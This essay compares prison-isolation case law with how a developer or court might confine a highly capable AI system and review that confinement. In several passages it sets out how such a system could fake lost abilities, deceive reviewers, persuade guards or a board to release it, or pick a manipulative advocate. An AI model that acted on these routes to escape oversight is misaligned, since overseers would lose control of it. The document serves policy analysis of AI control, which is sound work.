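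Each of Clymer and colleagues' arguments is weaker when a system is more capable than its overseers. The argument from inability, on which Anthropic partly relied, fails once a model is capable enough. The argument from controls requires that overseers can contain the system, and the argument from trustworthiness requires that they can tell when good behaviour is faked. To use the argument from AI advisers, the developer must first show that the advisers are trustworthy. A developer of very capable systems may therefore be unable to meet the burden of proof honestly, in which case the rule would in effect ban such systems.

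Some people would welcome that result, but critics can argue that the ban would also stop safe systems and any medicines or discoveries they might have produced, and that these losses would be as hard to see as wrongful confinements. A country that imposed the rule alone might also lose AI development to other countries. The burden of proof could still fall on the wrong party if the developer wrote the safety case, chose the evidence and decided whether it was good enough.

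Much of the evidence about a model comes from testing it, so a developer cannot complete the safety case before the model exists. A regulator could ask for one case before training, based on smaller models and the planned security, and another before release. Between the two, the system would be in confinement. If it turned out to be a moral patient and the developer could not prove it safe, the regulator would have good reason to refuse permission to sell it. But the developer's failure would not prove that the system was dangerous, and the state would still need grounds for keeping it switched off. The developer could at least pay for its storage, its agent and the search for a way to release it.

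## The reasons courts accept for maximum-security conditions

Prisoners in maximum-security conditions, meaning long-term isolation and close control, are usually serving a sentence or awaiting trial, so the state has already justified imprisoning them. It must justify the isolation separately, normally by predicting what the prisoner would do with more freedom inside the prison. These predictions are about escape, violence and influence over other people, which developers also fear from a very capable AI system.

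The U.S. Supreme Court and the European Court of Human Rights examined such predictions about a year apart. Both mostly sided with the prison authorities, but the European judges asked for much better reasons.

### Ohio's supermax prison

Ohio opened the Ohio State Penitentiary in 1998, after a riot in one of its maximum-security prisons. It could hold 504 prisoners, each alone in a 7-by-14-foot cell for 23 hours a day. A light stayed on day and night, and a prisoner who tried to shield it so that he could sleep faced punishment. Metal strips around the solid doors stopped prisoners from talking between cells. Prisoners ate alone, spent their one hour out of the cell in a small indoor room, and saw their rare visitors through glass. A prisoner could be kept there until his sentence ended, and he could not get parole while he was there.

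In *Wilkinson v. Austin* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court decided what procedure Ohio owed a prisoner before sending him to this penitentiary. The two sides had already settled a separate claim that the conditions there were cruel and unusual, so the Court did not rule on that claim.

The prisoners first had to show that they had a legal interest in staying out of Ohio's penitentiary. American law gives prisoners no general right to avoid a harsher prison, but it protects them from an "atypical and significant hardship" compared with ordinary prison life. Ohio's penitentiary met that standard, though thirty days in segregation had not in an earlier case, because it combined extreme isolation with an indefinite stay and the loss of parole. The Court added that the danger these men posed might well make the conditions necessary, but that this did not remove their interest in avoiding them. A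 custodian therefore owes a prisoner a fair procedure even when there is a good reason to isolate him.

Under the policy the Court reviewed, officials could consider a prisoner for the penitentiary when he entered the system after certain convictions, such as organised crime, or later for specified conduct, such as leading a gang. An official filled in a three-page form covering his violence, escape attempts, gang links and offences. The prisoner could see the form and received written notice of the reasons at least 48 hours before a hearing. There he could address a three-member committee and submit a statement, but he could not call witnesses. Placement required the committee's recommendation and the warden's approval. The prisoner then had 15 days to object before a central bureau made the final decision. Staff reviewed his file within 30 days of his arrival, and officials repeated the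 full process at least once a year.

The committee, the warden and the bureau could each stop a placement, and nobody later in the process could revive it. That rule protects the prisoner if the three judge independently. Suppose each approves 30% of mistaken recommendations. If their judgments are independent, only 2.7% of the mistakes get through all three, but if they all trust the same misleading form, as many as 30% might. The rule also moves some risk to other people. If each independently rejects 10% of justified recommendations, about 27% of the prisoners who belong in the penitentiary will stay in ordinary prisons, where they may hurt guards and other inmates.

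### The three Mathews factors

The Court decided whether the procedure was good enough using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. Under this test, judges weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including what the safeguards would cost.

The Court called the prisoner's interest "more than minimal" but gave it less weight than a free person's interest in staying out of prison, because a convicted prisoner has already lawfully lost most of his liberty. It approved of the safeguards against mistakes, which were notice, a chance to reply, short written reasons and several levels of review. The prisoner could also learn from the written reasons how to behave in future.

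The Court gave the most weight to the state's interest. It described gangs that murder inmates, guards and members of their families, and pointed out that further punishment hardly deters a man already serving life. It also noted that Ohio spent $34,167 a year on each inmate in ordinary maximum security and $49,007 on each inmate in the penitentiary, which left less money for education and training. The Court concluded that judges should defer substantially to prison managers before requiring them to spend money on more elaborate procedures.

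The argument about cost could equally favour the prisoner. Each man Ohio sent to the penitentiary by mistake cost it an extra $14,840 a year, so a careful hearing might have paid for itself. Ohio's record also weakens the case for deference. The state conceded that early placements had followed no consistent procedure, and it had sent men who were not high security risks to the penitentiary. Problems continued under its first written policy. Ohio did not adopt the policy the Court approved until 2002, after it had set up a committee and hired a national expert, and with a trial approaching.

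The Court approved that policy largely as Ohio had written it. It admitted that the record did not make entirely clear how the policy worked, so it relied on the text, the forms and what the lawyers said. Prisoners could sue again if the policy worked differently in practice. Whitemoor also had a policy that looked sound on paper, but its managers' returns recorded searches that nobody had properly made.

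A lower court had ordered Ohio to go further by letting prisoners call witnesses where this was safe, summarising all the evidence, avoiding vague or standard wording, and telling each prisoner twice a year what he had to do to get out and how long it would take. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected these requirements. It reasoned that hearings with witnesses would do little good and had obvious drawbacks, because gangs kill informers and officials had no simple way of knowing which witnesses would be safe.

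That reasoning has an awkward consequence for detainees who are hard to judge. Let W be the harm of a wrongful placement, d the amount by which a safeguard lowers the probability of one, and C the cost of the safeguard. Roughly, the *Mathews* test favours the safeguard if

dW > C

Suppose W, the harm from a mistake, is 20 times C, the burden of holding a hearing. A hearing that cuts the probability of a mistake from 10% to 4% reduces the expected harm by 0.06 × 20C, or 1.2C, so it is worth holding. If the detainee is so good at managing impressions that the hearing cuts the probability only to 9.5%, the reduction is 0.1C, and the hearing is not worth holding. Officials who cannot assess a detainee would then owe it fewer safeguards than officials who can, even though they make more mistakes. Under the test, judges can avoid this result by requiring a different safeguard. If questioning the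 detainee is useless, they might require an outside engineer to examine the evidence, which could reduce mistakes by more.

### Carlos the Jackal

Ilich Ramírez Sánchez, a Venezuelan better known as Carlos the Jackal, was one of the most wanted terrorists of the 1970s. France took him into custody on 15 August 1994, and in 1997 a French court sentenced him to life imprisonment for murdering two police officers and an acquaintance in 1975. The prison authorities kept him in solitary confinement for his first eight years and two months, until 17 October 2002. In *Ramirez Sanchez v. France* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether his solitary confinement was inhuman or degrading treatment, which Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids without exception.

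His cell measured 6.84 square metres. He could walk for two hours a day in a triangular yard 15 metres long, which narrowed from 7.5 metres wide at one end to 1 metre at the other. He met no other prisoners, but he had books, newspapers and television. Fifty-eight lawyers visited him, and one of them, who became his wife under Islamic law, came more than 640 times in less than five years.

The authorities first justified his isolation by ticking two boxes on a form, one for the need to stop him communicating with other prisoners and the other for undermining order and discipline in the prison. He had only just arrived, so the second box is very unlikely to have referred to anything he had done there.

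Officials renewed the order every three months, and for years they gave little explanation. In 1998 they cited Ramírez Sánchez's "character and record". An order of October 1999 was more specific and mentioned his ability to influence other inmates and the risk that he would escape with outside help. Officials then used almost the same sentence in three of their orders in 2000. He complained that they had filled in the reply to his comments before he had made any, and he received notice of one order more than five months late.

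These orders did not meet France's own rules. Under a justice ministry circular of December 1998, officials could isolate a prisoner only if they had genuine grounds and objective evidence that he might cause or suffer serious harm. They had to name the danger, such as escape or violence, and could not rely on the seriousness of his offence alone. They could extend isolation beyond a year only in exceptional cases.

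The European Court of Human Rights held that officials who extend a prisoner's prolonged isolation must give substantive reasons showing that they have reassessed him and considered any change in his behaviour or situation. The reasons must become "increasingly detailed and compelling" as time passes. Officials must also monitor his physical and mental health, and they cannot isolate him indefinitely. An independent judge must be able to review whether the isolation is justified.

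Both the ticked boxes and the repeated sentence fall far short of this. Yet by twelve votes to five the judges found no breach of Article 3. They relied on the decent physical conditions, the visits and news that made his isolation "partial and relative", the lack of proven harm to his health, and the danger he posed. They also gave the authorities credit for twice moving him to ordinary conditions. Although the majority set a strict standard for reasons, eight years of mostly poor ones did not lead it to find the treatment inhuman.

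All seventeen judges found a breach of Article 13, which guarantees an effective remedy. Ramírez Sánchez had gone to court in 1996, and in 1998 the Paris Administrative Court told him that solitary confinement was an internal matter it had no power to overturn. France's highest administrative court changed that rule only in July 2003, after his first period of isolation had ended. Even then, a remedy could be of little use. In 2005 he persuaded the Paris court to annul a later order because officials had not consulted the right board, but the court refused him compensation, reasoning that the facts would have justified the order anyway.

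### The five dissenting judges

Judge Casadevall, writing for himself and four others, accepted that some prisoners need special security and that the physical conditions were tolerable, but he objected to how long they had lasted. Conditions that someone can endure for a few months become harder to bear each year, and he thought no objective examination could justify more than eight years of them.

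The majority had compared the case with that of a prisoner in Denmark, whose isolation the Court had accepted in similar conditions. Casadevall replied that the Danish isolation lasted eleven and a half months, about an eighth as long as in this case. He also objected to the phrase "partial and relative". French law and the European standards referred only to solitary confinement, and he found no scale of severity in them that the majority could have used to rate this case.

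The dissenters thought the orders contained no real reasons, only general statements that officials often copied from one document to the next. Events had also contradicted these statements, since Ramírez Sánchez lived under ordinary conditions from October 2002 to March 2004, and again from January 2006, without any reported incident. The lack of incidents is fairly weak evidence of safety, but his placement shows that the authorities themselves thought an ordinary prison could hold him, which is hard to reconcile with years of orders describing isolation as necessary.

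The judges disagreed about why the prisoner was returned to isolation in 2004. The majority believed it was because he had told a television journalist that his attacks had no innocent victims. The dissenters said the Court had heard that the move was apparently meant to help an investigating judge. That purpose would have nothing to do with how dangerous he was in prison, so a court needs to know the true reason for isolation before it can assess it.

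The two sides also disagreed about his health. In July 2000 a prison doctor had found him in "quite astounding" physical and mental condition. Another warned in May 2001 that such long, strict isolation was bound to cause psychological harm eventually. The majority pointed out that no certificate up to October 2002 recorded such harm, and that he himself claimed to be in perfect health. Casadevall answered that a prisoner's toughness cannot make eight years of isolation acceptable. He was surely right. If courts wait for visible damage, the prisoners who cope best get the least protection, and a proud prisoner has to either admit he is suffering or weaken his legal case.

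### Florence and the later French case

The European Court of Human Rights returned to the subject in *Babar Ahmad and Others v. United Kingdom* (2012). The United States wanted Britain to extradite several men on terrorism charges, and the men argued that they would be held at ADX Florence, the federal supermax prison in Colorado. The court had to assess conditions that none of the men had yet experienced.

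The court found that extradition would not breach Article 3. It reasoned that if American courts convicted the men as charged, the authorities could justifiably treat them as a significant security risk. It did not accept that the prison service would send them to Florence automatically, since officials applied set criteria and held a hearing before a transfer. Prisoners there spent most of the day alone, but they had television, books, letters, and some telephone calls and visits. They could also talk to one another through the ventilation system, whereas Ohio's metal strips were designed to prevent prisoners from talking to each other. Florence ran a step-down programme through which prisoners could gradually earn more contact and eventually a transfer, and the judges thought the men would have a real chance of entering it.

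Much of this depended on the words "if convicted as charged". Ahmad later pleaded guilty to supporting the Taliban, was sentenced to twelve and a half years, much of which he had already spent in custody, and was back in Britain in 2015. The original charges would have been a poor basis for deciding his prison conditions.

In *Sekour v. France* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights considered isolation under the system France had built since the Carlos case. Sekour, an Algerian, had twice tried to reach Syria to join Islamic State. French prisons isolated him repeatedly between 2016 and 2023, for more than four years in total according to *Prisoners' rights*, the court's list of recent cases. The judges found no breach of Article 3, this time unanimously, and no breach of Article 13.

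Prisoners in Sekour's position could have a lawyer and argue their side, officials had to obtain a medical opinion, and a judge could suspend an isolation order. In the fastest procedure, the judge had 48 hours to decide. The European Court found that officials had based the two orders it examined on Sekour's own conduct and situation. It thought such safeguards could prevent long isolation from having effects contrary to Article 3.

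That last step is open to doubt, because a lawyer and a hearing do not reduce a prisoner's isolation. The better argument for the safeguards is that they make officials less likely to impose isolation unnecessarily. Sekour also made only general claims about his treatment and did not complain about his cell, so the judges had little to assess.

The judges examined only two orders because he had properly challenged only those two in the French courts. They declared the complaints about some eighteen others inadmissible, but counted the total time when judging how severe his treatment was. Better remedies have therefore made more work for the prisoner, who now has to contest each renewal as it comes.

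### What the decisions have in common

The courts disagreed about how much to demand, but they looked for much the same things: evidence about the particular prisoner, a stated risk, regular reviews, some limit on isolation and a way for the prisoner to get out of it. Some of these require an official who can judge the prisoner's character or intentions, while others depend on facts the official can establish without making that judgment.

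| Element | What satisfied the judges | Must an official be able to judge the prisoner? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual evidence | Convictions, violence, escape attempts, gang or terrorist links | Partly. Records can prove past acts but not present intentions |
| Stated risk | Escape, attacks, influence over other prisoners | Partly. Opportunities can be checked by inspecting the prison |
| Periodic review | Fresh reasons that deal with any change in the prisoner | Yes |
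| Limits on isolation | No complete sensory and social isolation; medical checks | Not for the ban itself, but doctors must be able to recognise harm |
| A route out | A transfer, or more contact in return for good conduct | Yes, if release from isolation depends on having changed |

The ban on complete isolation is the most robust of these rules, because an official can obey it even when mistaken about the prisoner or fooled by them. The European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly held that complete sensory isolation combined with total social isolation can destroy the personality, and that security cannot justify it.

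Review and release are the most fragile, since officials who know that a prisoner can fool them will stop giving much weight to reviews. The prisoner then stays where he is for the original reasons. Roughly the same thing happened to Ramírez Sánchez, though the cause in his case seems to have been bureaucratic habit rather than any special ability to fool officials.

### Kevin Mitnick and the telephone

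All these prisoners had convictions or faced serious charges, and the dangers officials described, such as gang murder, were familiar to judges. Judges would find it harder to assess a custodian's claim that a detainee has a technical ability they do not understand.

The FBI arrested the American hacker Kevin Mitnick in December 1988 for breaking into Digital Equipment Corporation's computers. According to his memoir, *Ghost in the Wires* (2011), a federal prosecutor told the magistrate that Mitnick could whistle into a telephone and launch a nuclear missile from NORAD, the joint U.S.-Canadian aerospace defense command. The magistrate denied him bail, and he says he then spent about eight months in solitary confinement, largely to keep him away from telephones.

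Much of this rests on Mitnick's own account, and he had good reason to make the authorities look foolish. Some retellings place the story in his second, longer imprisonment, which began in 1995. The prosecutor may also have said something less absurd that people exaggerated over the years. The story is still a useful test of the courts' reasoning, even if Mitnick embellished it.

If the hearing happened as Mitnick described, it had most of the outward features that courts look for. The prosecutor made a claim about a particular detainee, stated a definite risk and put it to a neutral judge. But the judge had no way to find out whether the claim was true. Mitnick's denial would have proved little, because a man who could start a nuclear war would deny it too. He could hardly prove that he lacked the ability, since he could deliberately fail any test of it.

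One question to the Air Force could have settled whether Mitnick could launch a missile by whistling, without anybody having to judge his abilities or his honesty. He would have needed a telephone, a line that reached a military computer, a computer that accepted whistled tones as commands, and a command that fired missiles. If any of these was missing, his skill made no difference, and NORAD did not control any missiles.

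Some concern about Mitnick was justified, because he was extremely good at talking employees of telephone and computer companies into giving him information, and he knew their systems well. By his own account, he was allowed to call only a few relatives and his lawyer while a guard watched, and he got round this by redialling behind his back while pretending to scratch it. When the guards caught on, they kept the telephone in the corridor, dialled the number themselves and passed him the receiver. This restriction took little effort and addressed something he could actually do. The story about the missiles would have justified almost any restriction, and nobody could have said when it would be safe to lift that restriction.

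Courts could ask a developer the same kind of question. If the developer says that a system would escape through the internet, an independent engineer can check whether the machine is connected to it, without giving the system a chance to manipulate the engineer or fake the result. This method works less well if the developer says that the system could talk anyone into letting it out, because its guards are part of the enclosure and nobody can inspect people the way they can inspect a cable. An engineer could still check how many people the system can reach and whether any one of them has the power to release it.

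### A system confined for what it can do

Suppose a developer trains a system that is better than any earlier one at breaking into computers and at persuasion. The system has followed its instructions in every test. The developer still runs it only on a disconnected machine, lets only three staff members talk to it, and gives its general capability as the reason. If the system is a moral patient, could the reasoning in these cases justify this treatment?

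The developer would have trouble with the first element, individual evidence, because none of these cases supports isolating someone for ability alone. Its evidence of ability is excellent, since it has measured this system directly, whereas a prison official may have only a rumour that a man belongs to a gang. But Ohio looked for offences and conduct. The French authorities did cite an ability, Ramírez Sánchez's influence over other inmates, but he was a convicted murderer, and the European Court of Human Rights found their fears reasonable in light of what he had done.

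A prison might reasonably put a burglar who used to be a locksmith behind a better lock. His skill affects how securely the prison must hold him, but it doesn't justify arresting locksmiths. The developer can argue that its system resembles the burglar because it has been in custody since it came into existence, so the only open question is how strict the custody should be. The comparison is imperfect because the U.S. Supreme Court gave Ohio's prisoners limited protection on the ground that their convictions had already lawfully taken their liberty, and the system has lost nothing through any fault of its own. If it has an interest in liberty at all, that interest should weigh as much as an unconvicted person's, and the brief hearing the Court accepted in *Wilkinson* would be too little.

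A rule confining every system above a certain level of capability would face a further objection. The European Prison Rules, which the judges quoted in the Carlos case, allow special high-security measures only for individuals, not for groups of prisoners. Under the rules, officials should also assess separately how dangerous a prisoner would be if he escaped and how likely he is to try. A system's capability is good evidence of how dangerous its escape would be and whether an attempt would succeed, but it is hardly evidence of whether the system will try. A custodian who cannot estimate that likelihood may want to assume the worst. The size of the possible harm might sometimes make that assumption proportionate, but the custodian would still have made no individual finding that the system is likely to try.

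The developer also cannot avoid these questions by never formally ordering isolation. In *Feilazoo v. Malta*, the European Court of Human Rights applied the same principles to isolation that existed in practice although no one had legally imposed it. A system that has never had contact with anyone outside the laboratory because no one has arranged any is isolated in much the same way.

The requirement to state a risk is easier to meet. "This system is too capable" resembles one of the ticked boxes, since it doesn't identify an event that the confinement is meant to prevent. A developer could instead state that "this system can find and use flaws in the software that runs hospital networks", which is specific enough for an outsider to test. The narrower claim also limits what the developer may do. It supports cutting the system off from networks, but the developer would need a separate reason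 to forbid it to talk to a philosopher, unless they could explain how the conversation would put a hospital at risk.

Reviews of an AI system's confinement would have to work differently from prison reviews. The European judges wanted officials to consider changes in the prisoner, but a system with fixed weights does not change. A developer whose only reason for confinement is the system's capability could therefore give the same reason each year, and it would still be true.

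But danger also depends on the world outside. Suppose the system can break into 40 widely used programs when the developer confines it, and engineers repair 38 of them within a year. The danger is then much smaller, even though the system hasn't changed. The danger also shrinks if other developers release equally capable systems, because confining this one then protects the public from very little. A review could examine both changes without assessing the system's goals, so even a custodian whom the system could easily deceive could carry it out. Such a review would work better for hacking than for persuasion, since engineers can't repair people's susceptibility to persuasion as they repair software. Even with hacking, the system might find new flaws after the known ones are repaired.

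A way to earn release is harder to provide. The lower court in Ohio wanted officials to tell each prisoner what conduct would get him a lower security level. An honest developer would have to tell this system that no conduct would help, because good behaviour would not make it less capable. It might be released if the world became better defended, as discussed above. The developer could also retrain it to remove the dangerous skill, although that might damage other abilities or goals that the system values. A partial release would be less drastic. Florence's step-down programme gradually gave prisoners more contact, and a developer could likewise let the system do useful work through a narrow channel that does not expose the hospital networks. The developer would need to be able to reverse each step.

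The ban on complete isolation is based on its effects on human beings, and nobody knows whether an AI system that runs for long periods without input or contact suffers anything comparable. Unless the developer suspends the system, someone would have to watch it for signs of harm. The system's own reports would be poor evidence either way, since training shapes what it says about itself. Ramírez Sánchez said he was well, which helped to defeat his claim. A company could train its system to say the same thing, so a court following the majority's approach would need to know about the training before giving the statement any weight.

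## Detainees restricted because of what they might say

A custodian can hardly decide a case fairly without hearing the detainee, who may know of an alibi, a mistake in the file or a change that nobody else has noticed. But some detainees are dangerous mainly because of what they say. A gang leader can order a killing by letter, and a preacher can win recruits in casual conversation. Prison authorities therefore control who hears such people.

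Restrictions on a detainee's communication seldom need to protect the judges. A Mafia boss's orders work on people who already obey him, and the judge who reads his appeal is not one of them. But an AI system more persuasive than humans might also sway the people at its hearing. The system may talk them into releasing it if they listen, but refusing to listen would deny it the chance to be heard that due process requires.

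### Four restrictions on prisoners' speech

Article 41-bis of Italy's prison law lets the justice minister suspend the ordinary prison rules for people linked to the Mafia or to terrorism. Italy extended it to the Mafia in 1992, after Cosa Nostra murdered the anti-Mafia judge Giovanni Falcone. A prisoner held under it usually gets one family visit a month, through glass, and staff read his letters. The minister can renew the restrictions if the prisoner can still communicate with his organisation.

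England isolates some prisoners because they might radicalise others. It holds them in separation centres, small units away from other inmates, where 26 men have spent time since 2017. Officials can send a prisoner there to stop him from spreading views that might encourage terrorism, or from using beliefs to undermine order in the prison. In April 2025 Hashem Abedi, a convicted terrorist, attacked three officers in one of the centres, and the government asked its independent reviewer of terrorism legislation to investigate. *Independent Review of Separation Centres* (Hall, 2025) supported the principle of separation but found serious faults in how the prison service applied it.

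One fault was that prisoners in the centres could write to and telephone prisoners elsewhere, subject to a risk assessment. Hall had seen written material that came out of a centre, and he blamed this fault partly on officials' fear of being sued. He also found that the referrals explaining why a prisoner belonged in a centre were poor. Many contained far too many intelligence reports and did not show how they supported the conclusion.

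The evidence is also easy to misread. Hall gives the example of a Muslim prisoner who takes food to a newly arrived Muslim. An officer might record this as grooming, when the man was only being kind or following a custom. Hall thinks staff can usually tell the difference from context, such as whether the newcomer later becomes hostile to officers, but he accepts that they will sometimes get it wrong.

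The Ministry of Justice's *Government response to the Independent Review of Separation Centres* (2026) accepted all 13 of Hall's recommendations. The government will stop prisoners in the centres from communicating with other prisoners, hold fewer formal reviews, and seek legislation to reverse a 2025 court decision that required more procedural protections for prisoners. It also promised a specialist team to write better referrals. If the existing referrals are as weak as Hall found, it would be better to improve them before making them harder to challenge.

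In the United States, the attorney general can impose Special Administrative Measures on a federal prisoner whose communications create a substantial risk of death or serious injury. The measures can limit the prisoner's contact to a few relatives and his lawyers, and forbid them to pass on what he says. American officials told Hall in 2025 that 55 federal prisoners were under such measures, 43 of them at Florence. Hall saw a drawback in orders from outside a prison, since they may keep someone in stricter conditions than prison officials think necessary.

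Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in July 2011, hoped to build a far-right movement from his cell. Prison staff read his letters and stop those they think could encourage violence or help create an extremist network. He sued the state, and in 2016 the Oslo District Court held that his isolation was inhuman but that the controls on his letters were lawful. In 2017 an appeal court overturned the finding about isolation and upheld the controls. The European Court of Human Rights declared his complaint inadmissible in 2018.

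| Regime | What the authorities must show | Who decides | When they review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 41-bis | Links with a criminal or terrorist organisation, and a continuing ability to contact it | The justice minister, with appeal to a court in Rome | After four years, then every two years |
| Separation centres | A risk of spreading terrorist views or of using beliefs to undermine order | Prison officials acting for the justice secretary | Every three months, though the government plans fewer reviews |
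| Special Administrative Measures | A substantial risk that communications will lead to death or serious injury | The attorney general | At least once a year |
| Breivik's letters | A risk that a particular letter will contribute to crime or threaten security | Prison staff, with recourse to the courts | Letter by letter |

Norway's method interferes least with harmless speech, since staff can stop one letter and send the next. But it works only if staff can recognise a dangerous letter. Italy's limits on visitors work even against messages that the guards do not understand, but they also block a great many innocent conversations. A custodian who is less capable than the detainee therefore has a reason to restrict who the detainee can communicate with instead of judging each message. For a system that might persuade anybody, that reasoning leads to cutting off all communication.

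None of the four regimes was designed for a detainee whose only known fault is being persuasive. English policy came close in 1968, when a government advisory committee, quoted by Hall, recommended segregating prisoners with a "capacity to dominate and manipulate others" without first finding them guilty of a specific offence. But the committee was writing about men already serving long sentences.

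### Bernardo Provenzano

Bernardo Provenzano, who reputedly led the Sicilian Mafia's Corleone clan, was very good at the kind of covert communication that Article 41-bis exists to prevent. He spent more than 40 years on the run and gave orders through small typed notes, some in code. Police caught him in 2006, and the authorities placed him under Article 41-bis. He was bedridden for his last three years, according to the Associated Press (2018), and his mind was failing. The minister nevertheless renewed the restrictions in March 2016, a few months before Provenzano died.

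In *Case of Provenzano v. Italy* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint about Provenzano's medical care but held that the last renewal of his restrictions breached the ban on inhuman or degrading treatment, because the Italian authorities had not adequately considered how his mental decline affected the danger he posed. The judges awarded no money because they thought the finding itself was sufficient redress.

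The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Case of Morabito v. Italy* (2025). Giuseppe Morabito, a former leader of the Calabrian Mafia, had been held under Article 41-bis since 2004 and was 88 when he complained. The judges doubted that a man in cognitive decline could maintain meaningful contact with his organisation. They required particularly compelling reasons for another extension, given his age and how long he had been under the restrictions. They also noted that fixed two-year extensions are badly suited to an illness that may progress quickly.

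Provenzano's crimes were as serious in 2016 as they had been in 2006, and the Mafia still existed. Only his abilities had changed, and that was enough to undermine the case for the restrictions. The case therefore depended on his ability to communicate effectively, though not on that alone, because Italy also relied on his ties to the Mafia.

By the same reasoning, a developer that had retrained a system to be less persuasive would have to reconsider its restrictions on that system. But a detainee can fake a loss of ability. Vincent Gigante, a New York Mafia boss, wandered around Greenwich Village in a bathrobe for years to convince prosecutors that he was insane, and admitted in 2003 that it had been an act. An AI system could similarly argue badly on purpose, so a custodian should give more weight to evidence that the detainee cannot easily control, such as a brain scan for a person or,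 for an AI system, a record of what the developer removed and how.

### AI against expert persuaders

Whether such restrictions are necessary depends partly on how persuasive AI systems are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human experts in four preregistered experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

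In three of the four, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a human or an AI system, without knowing which, and rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The researchers measured each persuader's effect as how many points higher agreement ended up than in the control group.

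| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | How much larger the AI effect was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

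The human persuaders had a financial incentive to do well. The best performer in each expert group won £1,000, and the debaters and tournament players also earned more for each conversation the more persuasive they were. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid research. They were coached for another eight hours using a tool that let them talk to the AI system, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they did slightly better, by one point, but this could easily have been chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the average for AI.

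The coached debaters matched the AI models only when the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed. The estimated difference was then 0.0 points, with a margin of less than two points either way. Without those limits, the models wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

The likely reason is the amount of information each model gave. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, while a restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. The truth of the claims did not seem to matter much. Participants who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up.

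In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI system by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions did not last. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of humans had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment.

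### From the public to trained reviewers

These results are strong evidence about paid volunteers discussing policy by text with strangers, but they don't establish how a trained reviewer would fare against a system arguing for its own release. The volunteers were mostly judging matters of opinion, and little depended on their answers. A reviewer has to answer a question of fact, can consult records and colleagues, and knows what the system stands to gain. Knowledge did help a little in the experiments, where AI's advantage over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

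Some differences would make a reviewer's position worse. The models had a few minutes and a general instruction to provide information, but a confined system might talk to the same reviewers for months and learn what convinces each of them. Training the guards at the Maze did not stop prisoners from manipulating them over a similar period. Knowing that the speaker is a machine may not help much either, since earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

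The fading of the effect gives limited protection, because a system needs the reviewers' agreement only until they let it out. If reviewers had to wait several months and confirm their decision before releasing any system, the effect would have time to fade, but every safe system would also stay confined for those months. The follow-up doesn't show whether a delay of a week or two would be enough.

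To find out whether a hearing is worth having, researchers would have to measure whether it makes reviewers more accurate, not just whether it changes their minds. Suppose reviewers who see only the files would release 80 of 100 safe systems and 20 of 100 dangerous ones. After also hearing the systems speak, they release 90 of the safe ones and 60 of the dangerous ones. The hearing corrected 10 wrongful confinements and caused 40 wrongful releases. If the reviewers had instead released 90 safe systems and 15 dangerous ones, the hearing would have reduced both kinds of error. Nobody has published such an experiment with parole board members, or with safety engineers judging an AI system.

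In the meantime, the result for the slowed-down models suggests that a tribunal could limit how much a system says at a hearing and how quickly. The system would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater, but courts have long experience of eloquent advocates and usually let the other side have one too. The limit would also make it practical to check the system's factual claims. If a clerk needs ten minutes per claim, checking 37 claims would take more than six hours, while checking 12 would take two.

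### A hearing while the system is suspended

Alexander and Simon propose a procedure that would largely avoid the danger of persuasion, because an AI monitor that is not itself a person would suspend a risky system before anyone debated its case. The monitor would follow a published procedure and have legal limits like those on the police. AI persons would also promise to report any dangerous goals they noticed in themselves.

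The system would name a human or AI agent in advance to speak for it at the review by the mixed board of humans and AI persons, and it could appeal the decision. The government would keep a register of agents, and the board would appoint one for any system that had not chosen. If a system had already done serious harm, a trial would follow its suspension, with a heavier burden of proof because the punishment might include permanent alteration or deletion.

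Alexander and Simon suggest that the system could take part in a review in a virtual space, and think a trial should ideally happen in one, provided the space is secure. But cybersecurity only prevents the system from escaping through the software. Even if the space is perfectly secure, the system's words must still reach the board, and if they persuade the board, it will release the system.

Keeping the system suspended avoids this danger, but letting it choose its own agent brings some of it back. A manipulative system could choose an equally persuasive AI, or a human it had already won over. The government could require systems to choose from a list of approved agents. A safe system might then have an agent it doesn't trust, though it would still have more choice than many defendants who rely on a court-appointed lawyer.

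### Special advocates

British courts have used a comparable arrangement when the government relies on secret evidence. After the September 2001 attacks, Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial, based partly on intelligence it withheld from them. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, could see the secret material and challenge it in closed hearings on the suspect's behalf. But after seeing the material, the advocate could not discuss the case with the suspect without permission.

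Eleven of the detainees took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, which decided *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* in 2009. The judges thought a special advocate could do much to make up for secrecy, but only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. If the government said that a man had attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates, he could tell his advocate where he had really been. If it said only that he belonged to an extremist network, he could do little more than deny it. The Court found that four of the men had not had a fair chance to challenge their detention, because the allegations disclosed to them were too general or left out the crucial link to terrorism.

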